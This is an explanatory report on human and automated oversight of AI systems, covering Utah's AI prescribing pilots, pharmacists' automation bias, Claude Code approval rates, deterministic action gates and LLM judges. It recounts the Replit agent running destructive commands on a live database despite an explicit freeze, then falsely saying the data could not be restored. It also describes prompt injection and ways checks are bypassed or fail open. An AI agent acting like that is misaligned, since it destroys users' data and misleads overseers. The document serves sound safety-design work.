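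In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, so there is no earlier doctor's decision to rely on. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes how the app takes photos of the patient's face, asks about medical history and scores the severity of the acne. It can prescribe only topical treatments, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. A doctor approves the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks weekly samples. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month.

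The last two columns of the table give 95% upper bounds on the rate of serious errors if reviewers find none. These bounds assume one prescription per patient, independent cases and reviewers who notice every serious error.

| Pilot | Doctor approves before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later review | Bound after first stage | Bound after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | 1.2% | 0.24% |
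| Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly sample | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Nolla: first prescriptions for acne | First 100 | Up to the 500th | Weekly sample | 3% | 0.6% |

Nolla's smaller samples provide weaker evidence, but they are easier to defend because a poor choice of acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. The number of reviews should depend on how much harm an error could do. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000, a company would need to review about 30,000 renewals and find no serious errors.

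Nolla's terms also reflect some of the objections to the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's outputs and allows it to share data with state-vetted outside auditors.

### The position in December 2026

Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists a fourth pilot, from August AI, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. State officials have also asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

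Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage in August, according to Fierce Healthcare. By then, the state had formed a working group with the board. The slides for the board also list one drug removed from the permitted list, stronger requirements on health records and clearer terms on liability. The original 12-month agreement ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but it is unclear whether the state granted it.

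The state has also begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, but no results appear to be public as of early December. The review will be most useful if outside doctors examine a random sample of the renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved, as well as the ones they questioned. The outside doctors should see each patient's full health record and decide for themselves before learning what the AI recommended.

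## People approving what an AI proposes

Doctors in the first stage of Utah's pilots see the AI's recommendation and decide whether to approve it. Experiments with pharmacists suggest that people working this way catch more errors than they do alone, but that wrong advice also leads them to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. Approval is a much weaker check on software agents, whose users may face hundreds of approval requests a day. In one test, people approved about six out of seven dangerous commands.

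### Checking pills with advice that is sometimes wrong

Corey Lester's group at the University of Michigan built an AI that identifies pills from photographs. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of it with 30 American pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared a reference picture of the prescribed drug with a photo of a filled vial, then accepted or rejected the vial. They did this 100 times with the AI and 100 times without it.

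Half of the pharmacists got "black-box" advice, four boxes showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw how certain the AI was. The software made 50 slightly different predictions for each photo and plotted their probabilities as a histogram. A tall peak meant the predictions agreed, and a flat spread meant the AI was unsure.

The AI is normally about 98.5% accurate, but the researchers included extra mistakes so that the pharmacists would see enough of them. In each set of 100 vials, the AI rejected 16 correct ones and accepted two incorrect ones. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

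| Vial contains | AI's advice | No AI | Black-box AI | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill | Reject (good advice) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill | Accept (bad advice) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill | Accept (good advice) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill | Reject (bad advice) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without AI are averages for all wrong pills and all right pills.)

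Overall, the pharmacists missed 18.8% of the wrong pills when working alone, about 9.5% with the black-box AI and about 5% when they could also see its uncertainty. The AI helped them even though it was less accurate than they were. Its advice was right for 82 of the 100 vials, while pharmacists working alone were right 91.3% of the time.

The last row of the table gives the best evidence of automation bias. Pharmacists working alone wrongly rejected 5.4% of the correct vials. When the black-box AI advised them to reject a correct vial, they did so 18.8% of the time. The bad advice therefore caused an estimated 13 or so extra wrong rejections per 100 such vials. Attributing the full 18.8% to automation bias would overstate it, because pharmacists make some of the same mistakes alone.

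Even 13 in 100 may be too high, because the vials that fooled the AI may also have been harder for people. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of AI and found that 93% of the AI’s errors involved two pills of the same colour and shape.

Accepting a wrong pill is the more dangerous mistake, but there is much less evidence on it. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong pills that the AI had accepted, so each group made 30 such decisions. The black-box group got 23 right, and the group shown the AI's uncertainty got 25 right. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protects against this kind of bad advice, but the groups differed by only two decisions.

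Showing uncertainty also made some pharmacists too cautious. The group that saw it rejected 5.9% of the correct vials that the AI had accepted, compared with 0.8% in the black-box group. An average American community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so at these rates it would recheck about 72 correct vials a week instead of 10. Catching more wrong pills may justify the extra work.

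The effect on speed is less clear. Average decision times ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds with the uncertainty display and from 5.1 to 9.3 seconds with the black-box AI. Both groups were slowest when the AI rejected a correct vial. But the groups were made up of different people, and the black-box group was about seven years older on average. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked eye movements in the same experiment and found that the uncertainty display made pharmacists look at the original pictures for longer. That is hard to reconcile with faster decisions.

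The eye tracking also showed that pharmacists looked at the photo of the vial as many times with the AI as without it. Automation bias can therefore affect someone who is looking at the evidence, so a hospital can't rule it out by confirming that staff opened the right screen.

### Amazon's system for prescription directions

Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC is an early example of a language model working under human review. It turned doctors' shorthand into directions that patients could follow, as Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*. Normally, a technician types these directions and a pharmacist checks them. A mistake can be fatal, such as typing "once daily" for a weekly dose of methotrexate, a drug for cancer and arthritis.

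Fixed rules first put the doctor's text into a standard form. The language model then picked out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra details, and further rules assembled these into a sentence. The software made no suggestion if the result conflicted with a drug database, if one component had two values, or if an essential component was missing. Otherwise, the technician could use or edit the suggestion, and a pharmacist still checked the directions.

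MEDIC's ability to withhold a suggestion mattered more than the skill of its model. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, a rival model trained on 1.5 million examples would have caused about 1.5 times as many near misses as MEDIC. But on the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion, the rival would have caused 0.58 times as many. It did worse overall because it also wrote confident directions for the difficult cases that MEDIC left to people.

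When Amazon put MEDIC into use, near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The before-and-after comparison was with an older suggestion system, not with technicians working unaided. A near miss here is an error that a pharmacist catches and sends back, so the number would also fall if pharmacists became less careful. Technicians adopted 28.5% more suggestions than before and edited the adopted ones 44.3% less. Either better suggestions or automation bias would explain these changes. Amazon could have distinguished the two by having other pharmacists recheck a random sample of approved directions without seeing MEDIC's suggestions.

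MEDIC also compared what the technician had typed with the doctor's original text and flagged differences. It caught 95.1% of past near misses in an offline test but did less well in live use, although Pais and colleagues do not give the live figure. The offline test used only errors that pharmacists had already caught, so it is weak evidence of how well MEDIC catches errors that pharmacists tend to miss.

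### Language models that review prescriptions

MEDIC's comparison of two texts is an execution check, but newer language models can also check the order itself. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 hospital pharmacists on the same 100 questions about prescription review. On questions with one correct answer, the best model scored 94.1%, and the averages for the three ranks of pharmacist ranged from 83.3% to 90.2%. On questions with several correct answers, the best model scored 80% and the pharmacists 20% to 23%, but there were only ten such questions.

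The remaining questions required a written answer that identified the problem and proposed a solution. The best model scored 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for the most senior pharmacists. Both scores are low partly because an answer that put the problem in the wrong category got no marks.

The test favoured the models in some ways. Pharmacists could not look anything up, though they can at work, and the cases came from textbooks that may have been in the models' training data. But the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

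Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists review 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese hospital, with and without a small language model that had access to the drugs' official leaflets. Experts had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The pharmacists caught 34 of these without the model and 61 with it, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12.

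The model alone caught all 62 real problems but also raised 15 false alarms. The pharmacists dismissed ten of the false alarms but accepted the other five, and they wrongly dismissed one real problem. Their review raised overall accuracy from 93.0% to 97.2% only by removing false alarms.

The model missed no inappropriate prescriptions, so the study could not show whether a pharmacist would notice one that the model had passed. This gap is serious because the pharmacists were working twice as fast and had a reason to concentrate on the flagged prescriptions. Liu and colleagues recommend regular audits of the unflagged ones. They also warn that false alarms would be a bigger problem where errors are rarer. About 80% of the model's alerts were correct in this sample, but only about 35% would be if one prescription in 20 were inappropriate, which could lead to alert fatigue.

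### How often users approve an agent's actions

Agents that write code or operate a computer can ask for approval far more often than a pharmacy system does. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission for each such action by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

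The useful figure is how often users stop dangerous commands. A high approval rate, like a high override rate for drug alerts, does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but not which behaviour it would measure. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

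An automated checker that uses a second AI model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the checker's.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automated checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also had no code or data of their own at risk, and a programmer responsible for a company's live database would probably be more careful. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by this lack of risk, which was the same at the start of the session.

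Many users stop approving an AI agent's individual actions as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, use of full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the study, notes that some of this increase may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences rather than from growing trust.

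Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, up from 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This can be sensible for edits that are easy to undo, but interrupting the agent can't restore something it has permanently deleted.

### The database deletion at Replit

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted live business data. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had spent nine days using it to build an app with a database of executives' contact details. He had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. SaaStr's *Replits new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* describes how the agent ran destructive commands on the live database after a search returned no results.

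The agent also broke a rule to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to Analytics India Magazine. The freeze and the rule were both written instructions to the agent, and no software enforced them. An interlock would have blocked any change to the live database until Lemkin approved it.

But an approval request might not have been enough. PulseAugur quotes a Replit announcement that its apps had until then used one database for both development and live customer data. Lemkin had not realised this. If the agent had asked him to approve deleting some records, he might have assumed they were test data and agreed. For the request to be useful, the agent would have had to tell him that the records were live and how many the command would delete.

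The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered it himself, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Replit did. Either way, a working backup limited the damage, which could have been worse if Lemkin had believed the agent and stopped trying.

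Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to NDTV. Within days, the company began giving apps separate development and live databases. It also introduced a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent before it touches any code. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it does not depend on the agent following instructions or on a person noticing a bad command. It resembles ISMP's advice to keep paralysing drugs out of areas that do not routinely need them.

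Replit's documentation states that the two kinds of database have run on different infrastructure since December 2025. A user can still change the live database by publishing an update, and the documentation warns that some updates need careful planning to avoid losing data. Human approval is therefore still useful at publishing, where there are fewer decisions and each one matters more.

### When to ask and what to show first

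Asking people to approve every action uses up their attention on harmless requests. The alternative is to ask only about risky ones. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, the agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project, because users can review the edits later. Most other actions go through the automated checker. A person could take the checker's place for the few most dangerous actions, but the software has to identify those correctly, because nobody will review a dangerous action it has classed as safe.

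Fewer requests would not solve the whole problem either, because Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. The form of the request may matter as much as the number. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they want a different feature. It does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in a long plan. Approval is also of little use unless software prevents the agent from departing from the plan.

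Another option is to have people reach their own answer before they see the AI's, which makes their check more independent. In *Comparison of pharmacist evaluation of medication orders with predictions* (2020), for instance, pharmacists rated each order as typical or atypical before the software displayed its prediction.

In the pill experiment, pharmacists working alone missed 18.8% of wrong pills, and the AI accepted two of the 24 wrong pills in each set, or 8.3%. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1.6% of wrong pills. But to get the miss rate that low, a pharmacist would have to change her answer every time the AI correctly disagreed with her, and people may not do this.

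Kim and colleagues cite two studies with opposite results. Doctors diagnosed cases more accurately when they answered before seeing the AI's advice. Veterinary radiologists did worse when they answered first, because they rarely changed their first answer.

Kim and colleagues compared advice shown from the start with advice that appeared only when the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's answer. Fifty pharmacists rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100 after every vial. When the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right pill, trust fell by about 18 points, compared with 16 when the same bad advice had been visible from the start. Correct predictions raised trust by only about three points on average. A system that often interrupts people with false alarms could lose their trust quickly, but the study did not report which method led to better decisions.

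An AI can also show people its evidence without its conclusion. Lester and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made better decisions whether they received only an explanation or a recommendation as well, but only those who received the explanation alone learned more. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, people who got explanations they could check against the image were less likely to accept wrong advice without checking it.

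Deciding before seeing the AI's proposal takes too long for hundreds of small commands, but it could work for a few serious ones. Before an agent deletes a database, its user could type the name of the database she expects it to delete, and the software could block the deletion if the names differ. Utah's reviewing doctors could also decide first on a random sample of prescription renewals. Comparing those decisions with their ordinary approvals would help show how much the AI's recommendations influence them.

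## Fixed rules that check an AI agent's action before it runs

A pre-execution gate is a fixed program that allows or rejects an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. A simple example is software that won't delete a database until the user types its name. In a simulated airline service, four gates raised an agent's success rate by blocking mistakes that would otherwise have left wrong records without an error message. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden action never happens, whatever the language model produces, but this protects a patient only if every action passes through the gate, the record contains enough information to apply the rule, and the record is accurate.

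### How a gate decides

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the process into three steps. The agent proposes an action by choosing it from a fixed list and filling in the details. The gate, which contains no language model, then applies a written rule. If the gate allows the action, a separate program carries it out. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write the decision as a function:

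g(tool, arguments, state) → allow or reject

The tool is the kind of action, the arguments are its details, and the state is the current record. When a rule rejects an action, the record does not change, and the agent receives a reason so that it can try something else.

Suppose an agent proposes to renew a patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, at 3 mg for 30 days. The rule allows a renewal only if the prescription is active, the dose is unchanged and the record contains a clotting test from the past 12 weeks. The prescription is active at 3 mg, but the last test was five months ago, so the rule blocks the renewal. If the patient tells the agent that she had a test last week, the rule still blocks the renewal until the result is in the record.

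This gate checks the order itself, which a bar-code interlock does not, so it could catch some mistakes like the one at UCSF. It is also fast. One gate discussed below took about three microseconds per decision, so nobody has to wait for it the way nurses wait for a colleague to double-check a dose.

Some gates change an action instead of rejecting it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes a fixed layer between a language model and an insulin pump. If the model proposes a dose that would put too much insulin in the patient's body, the layer reduces it to the maximum allowed. If blood sugar is low and falling fast, the layer cancels the dose. Reducing a dose can make sense for a pump that has to act every few minutes, but it would be a poor choice for most prescriptions. At UCSF, it would have changed 38½ tablets to the largest permitted dose.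 That dose would still not have been what the doctor meant, and the change would have hidden her mistake from her.

### Four gates in a simulated airline

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. The benchmark's airline has a written policy that its tools only partly enforce. For example, the cancellation tool may check only that a reservation exists, then cancel it even if the policy forbids that. After each conversation, the benchmark checks whether the final database is correct.

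The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small older model. It attempted 50 tasks five times each and succeeded in 74 of the 250 attempts (29.6%). In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Someone reading the conversation could easily think the agent had done its job. These unreported errors resemble the unnoticed medication errors in Sydney.

Reddy and colleagues then added four gates. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked action.

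| Gate | What it blocks | Times it fired | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations ruled out by the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read first | Changes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Removing bags or charging the wrong price for them | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

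With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 attempts (42.0%), a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a replication with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task, the success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain. The agent also became more consistent in the original test, where the share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

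Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate fired, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Across several model settings, agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The cancellation gate relied on the database, so the customer's false information did not affect it.

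Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. But when they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points, and removing any one of the others raised success by 3 to 6 points. Without confidence intervals for these changes, it is hard to say how much each gate contributed. The 161 correct blocks are also weaker evidence than 161 separate cases, because the same gate can block an agent repeatedly. On one task, this kept happening and the agent failed all five attempts.

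The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it always gave the same answer to the same input. A fixed program applies its rule consistently even when the rule is bad. The table covers only the actions that the gates blocked, so it does not show how many forbidden actions they let through.

The stronger GPT-5.2 succeeded in 61.2% of attempts without gates and 71.6% with them. The confidence interval for this gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not replicate the result. Gates fired in 43 of the 250 attempts, so this model also attempted actions that the rules forbid. Newer models may do so less often.

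The experiment has two other weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks throughout, so the gates may work less well on new ones. They also didn't test whether reminding the agent of the same rules would have helped as much. A reminder would probably not have stopped the agent from believing the customer's false story, but it might have prevented other mistakes.

### When the tool already enforces the rule

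The benchmark also has a retail service, whose tools already reject many forbidden actions. For instance, if an agent tries to cancel an order that is no longer pending, the tool returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. The agent can use the error to correct its mistake, so a gate that checks the same condition adds little. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that chance could explain. Part of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

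But in *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found many violations in the same retail service. They used a language model to turn the written policy into fixed rules, then enforced the rules with a gate that doesn't use a language model. Violations fell from 30.8% of the agent's changes to 6.9%, while task success fell only slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%. The gate mostly blocked changes that the customer had not confirmed. An unconfirmed change can still produce the right final database, so the benchmark can count it as a success.

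A gate's value therefore depends partly on what researchers measure. The retail gate mostly protected the customer's right to approve a change, and the final record does not show whether the customer approved. The size of the benefit also depends on how one reads the policy. Under a reading that lets a single "yes" cover several announced changes, violations fell from 13.6% to 5.3%.

In the airline service, where forbidden changes often leave the database wrong, the same system cut violations from 66.3% of changes to 2.6%. The agent made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but succeeded at more tasks, so it was not simply avoiding violations by doing nothing.

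### When the gate crashes

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so if a gate crashes, the action goes ahead. This prevents a bug in the gate from blocking legitimate work. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, designed a gate that fails closed, so an error blocks the action.

Suppose an agent proposes 20,000 actions, one in 20 of them forbidden, and the gate crashes on one in 1,000. If crashes are random, failing open will let through about one forbidden action, while failing closed will block about 19 legitimate ones. Failing open may be riskier than this estimate suggests, because crashes may not be random. An unusual request is more likely both to crash the gate and to be dangerous, and an attacker who finds a request that crashes the gate can use it again.

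The same choice arises when information is missing, even if nothing crashes. If the allergy field is blank, the rule "Block penicillin if the record lists a penicillin allergy" lets the order through, while "Allow penicillin only if the record confirms no penicillin allergy" blocks it. Yu and colleagues' system supports both kinds of rule, with the second preferred for confirmations and permissions.

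Programmers can also make a system fail open without intending to. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 146 gaps across 30 of them where the program carried on with a default or treated a failure as a normal result. One optional safety check asked a language model for a verdict. The check could end in six ways, five of which allowed the action. Two later guards would have blocked the action if they had received an error, but the first check had already turned the error into an approval.

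Failing closed, or blocking the action when the gate fails, is the better default for a prescription renewal, which can usually wait for a person. It is less suitable in an emergency, as when frozen dispensing cabinets affected patients. If an agent is trying to stop an infusion that is harming a patient, blocking the agent is dangerous. A safety case should therefore state, for each kind of action, what happens when the gate fails and who receives the alert.

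### What the authorisation theorem guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu argue that trustworthy agents require fixed boundaries outside the model. A language model reads its instructions and the documents it retrieves as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a document, and the model may follow it. Training can make this rarer, but an attacker can imitate any wording or label the model has learned to treat as trusted.

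Their theorem concerns a gate with a fixed list of actions and a rule that allows or denies each proposed action. Suppose the gate always gives the same answer to the same input, contains no language model, and controls every action. Then nothing the agent's language model writes can cause an action that is not on the list or that the rule denies.

The proof assumes that an action runs only if the gate allows it, and that the gate's output depends on the proposed action and its context, not on how persuasive the model's text is. It follows almost directly that a denied action never runs, so a safety case that relies on the theorem needs evidence for these assumptions.

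The theorem concerns authorisation, meaning which actions the rule permits, not whether those actions are safe. The baggage gate could fully satisfy it. Yu and colleagues also tested their gate against prompt injection in a simulated bank. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the gate and in none with it. But in eight of the 288 cases with the gate, the attack prompted the agent to pay somebody already in the customer's payment history, which the rule allowed. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for medical devices. Under stated assumptions, its gateway prevents an agent from sending commands to a device, but this does not establish clinical safety.

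Bhattarai and Vu also write that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". This is too strict as a general safety standard, because no nurse or pharmacist could meet it. The claim is more convincing for deliberate attacks. A measured error rate is useful when future cases resemble past ones, but an attacker can keep searching for a case that gets through.

### Actions that bypass the gate

The first premise is that every action passes through the gate. Software can leave some paths unchecked, much as Vanderbilt had no bar-code scanning in radiology. Weng and colleagues found 101 gaps across 28 of the 40 systems. In each gap, a check covered the main path through the program but missed at least one other path. In the retail test, NOMOS did not apply its confirmation rule to the tool that changes a customer's address, and nine of the 40 remaining violations were calls to that tool.

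An agent with a general-purpose tool is especially hard to control. A gate on the renewal tool does little good if the agent can also email the pharmacy or run its own commands on the database. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that agents built for one narrow task are easier to secure, partly because it is easier to specify what they must not do. A renewal agent might need only four or five tools, and an assessor could check that every call to them goes through the gate.

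### Rules that the record cannot settle

The second premise is that a program can apply the rule using the record. The program can check whether a prescription is active or whether a total dose exceeds a maximum, but it cannot check whether a dose is sensible for a frail patient unless somebody defines "sensible" in measurable terms.

Doshi and colleagues propose deriving rules from a hazard analysis. Developers list the people the agent could affect, the losses they could suffer, and the behaviour that could cause each loss. They then decide which actions to block, require, allow freely or send to a person for confirmation. For an agent that renews prescriptions, they might block renewals of stopped drugs and require a message to the doctor after each renewal. Required actions matter because a check that only blocks actions cannot make the agent take one it has omitted.

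Mondl and colleagues worked with a policy of 88 rules for agents that use simulated hospital records. Earlier researchers had written fixed checks for 23 of the rules, and Mondl's team used language models to turn more of them into checks, including a rule that the agent must check for allergies before ordering a medicine. They then replayed recorded runs through the resulting checks, which blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent had tried to change a record.

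This is not evidence that the gate would be useful, because a gate that rejected every change would have blocked 100%, and most of the recorded runs came from ordinary tasks, not attacks. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the gate covered but not whether agents could still do their work. They warn that developers may turn off protections that are too restrictive.

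*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concludes, more optimistically, that simple fixed rules can enforce many stated requirements without making agents less useful, although some requirements still need a model's judgement. The effect on usefulness depends heavily on the task. In a simulated office chat service, Yu and colleagues allowed the agent to contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. This stopped the attacks, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Users often wanted the agent to act on something it had found in a message, and the rule could not distinguish this from following an attacker's instruction.

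Turning a policy into rules also introduces mistakes. In the retail test, the language model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have proceeded. Automatic checks caught this rule, but they could not detect policy clauses that the model had missed, and the gate does not enforce those clauses. The final airline rules wrongly blocked some permitted cabin upgrades. The separate, hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to check them had the same error, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it, just as a second nurse can make the same mistake as the first.

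### Records that are wrong or out of date

The third premise is that the record is accurate. A gate that relied on the pharmacy's mistaken lamivudine entry would have done no better than the scanner. Utah's renewal system has a similar weakness, because dispensing history may not show that a doctor has stopped a drug. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this premise by sending money to a bank customer, because the attacker would then appear in the payment history as a known contact whom the rule allows the agent to pay.

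A record can also be right but late. Suppose an agent orders a dose and the connection fails before the agent receives a reply. Sending the order again could give the patient two doses if the first order went through, but doing nothing could leave her without any if it didn't. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem in simulated patient records. In 60 cases where a change had gone through but the reply was lost, one model created 51 duplicates when software simply retried the request and none when software compared the record before and after the first attempt.

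That comparison works only if the change is already visible. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid the completed change from the software, all four models they tested failed in all 60 cases. A unique number on each order would be a stronger safeguard, because the pharmacy's system could reject a repeated order even if the agent's copy of the record was out of date.

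## A second AI model as the checker

A second language model can read what the agent did and flag anything that seems wrong, including mistakes that a fixed gate misses because nobody wrote a rule for them. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. In simulated hospital records, judges caught most planted faults once they could see what the records contained. Adding more judges helped little, because models tend to make the same mistakes, but adding a rule-based checker helped a lot. When faults are rare, most warnings from even a good judge can be false alarms.

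### Planting faults in correct runs

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents carry out doctor-written tasks, such as looking up a blood test or ordering potassium, in the simulated records of 100 patients. Only three of the 300 tasks required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 more. Two agents attempted every task, and Ghafouri kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripted runs filled the gaps, bringing the total to 193 correct runs.

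Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs and planted one fault in each. In one kind of fault, the agent orders magnesium without first looking up the patient's magnesium level, but the order and the final answer are the same as in the original run.

Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) judged the correct and faulty runs separately. A judge could catch every fault by flagging every run, so Ghafouri used a paired score that gives no credit for this:

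score = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) scores a judge on how well it distinguishes faulty runs from correct ones. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. A test in a simulated customer-support service shows why this score is needed. A judge that read only the agent's reply flagged 34% to 76% of faults, depending on their type, even though these faults had not changed the reply. It flagged the original, correct runs just as often, so it scored 0.

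### What a judge needs to see

Ghafouri gave the judges different amounts of information. The table shows their average results when they had instructions to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Score when the fault left the answer unchanged | Score when the fault changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
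| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first score has to be near zero, because a judge given only the answer can't tell a faulty run from a correct one when the answer is unchanged. But these judges did no better when the fault changed the answer. A wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one if the judge has nothing to compare it with. The judges also flagged more than half of the correct runs.

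Tool calls show what the agent looked up and ordered, which was enough to reveal many faults. Adding the record's responses, such as the actual test results, raised the overall score by a further 0.39 and eliminated most of the false alarms. The score rose most for misreported values, by 0.64.

Giving the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri's experiment does not establish why. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of judges for web-browsing agents, found that an agent's reasoning can mislead a judge. In one case, a judge wrongly concluded that an agent had bought a box of cereal. Giving a judge the agent's reasoning resembles a primed check by a second nurse.

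In nine of the 40 explanations that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge identified a contradiction between a reported value and the record but still rated the run safe. Clearer instructions might fix this, although a clinical safety checklist made only a small difference in the experiment.

Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for Gemma 3, the general model of the same size. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. This is only one pair of models and nine overdoses, but it is a good reason for a hospital to test a judge on overdoses before relying on its medical training.

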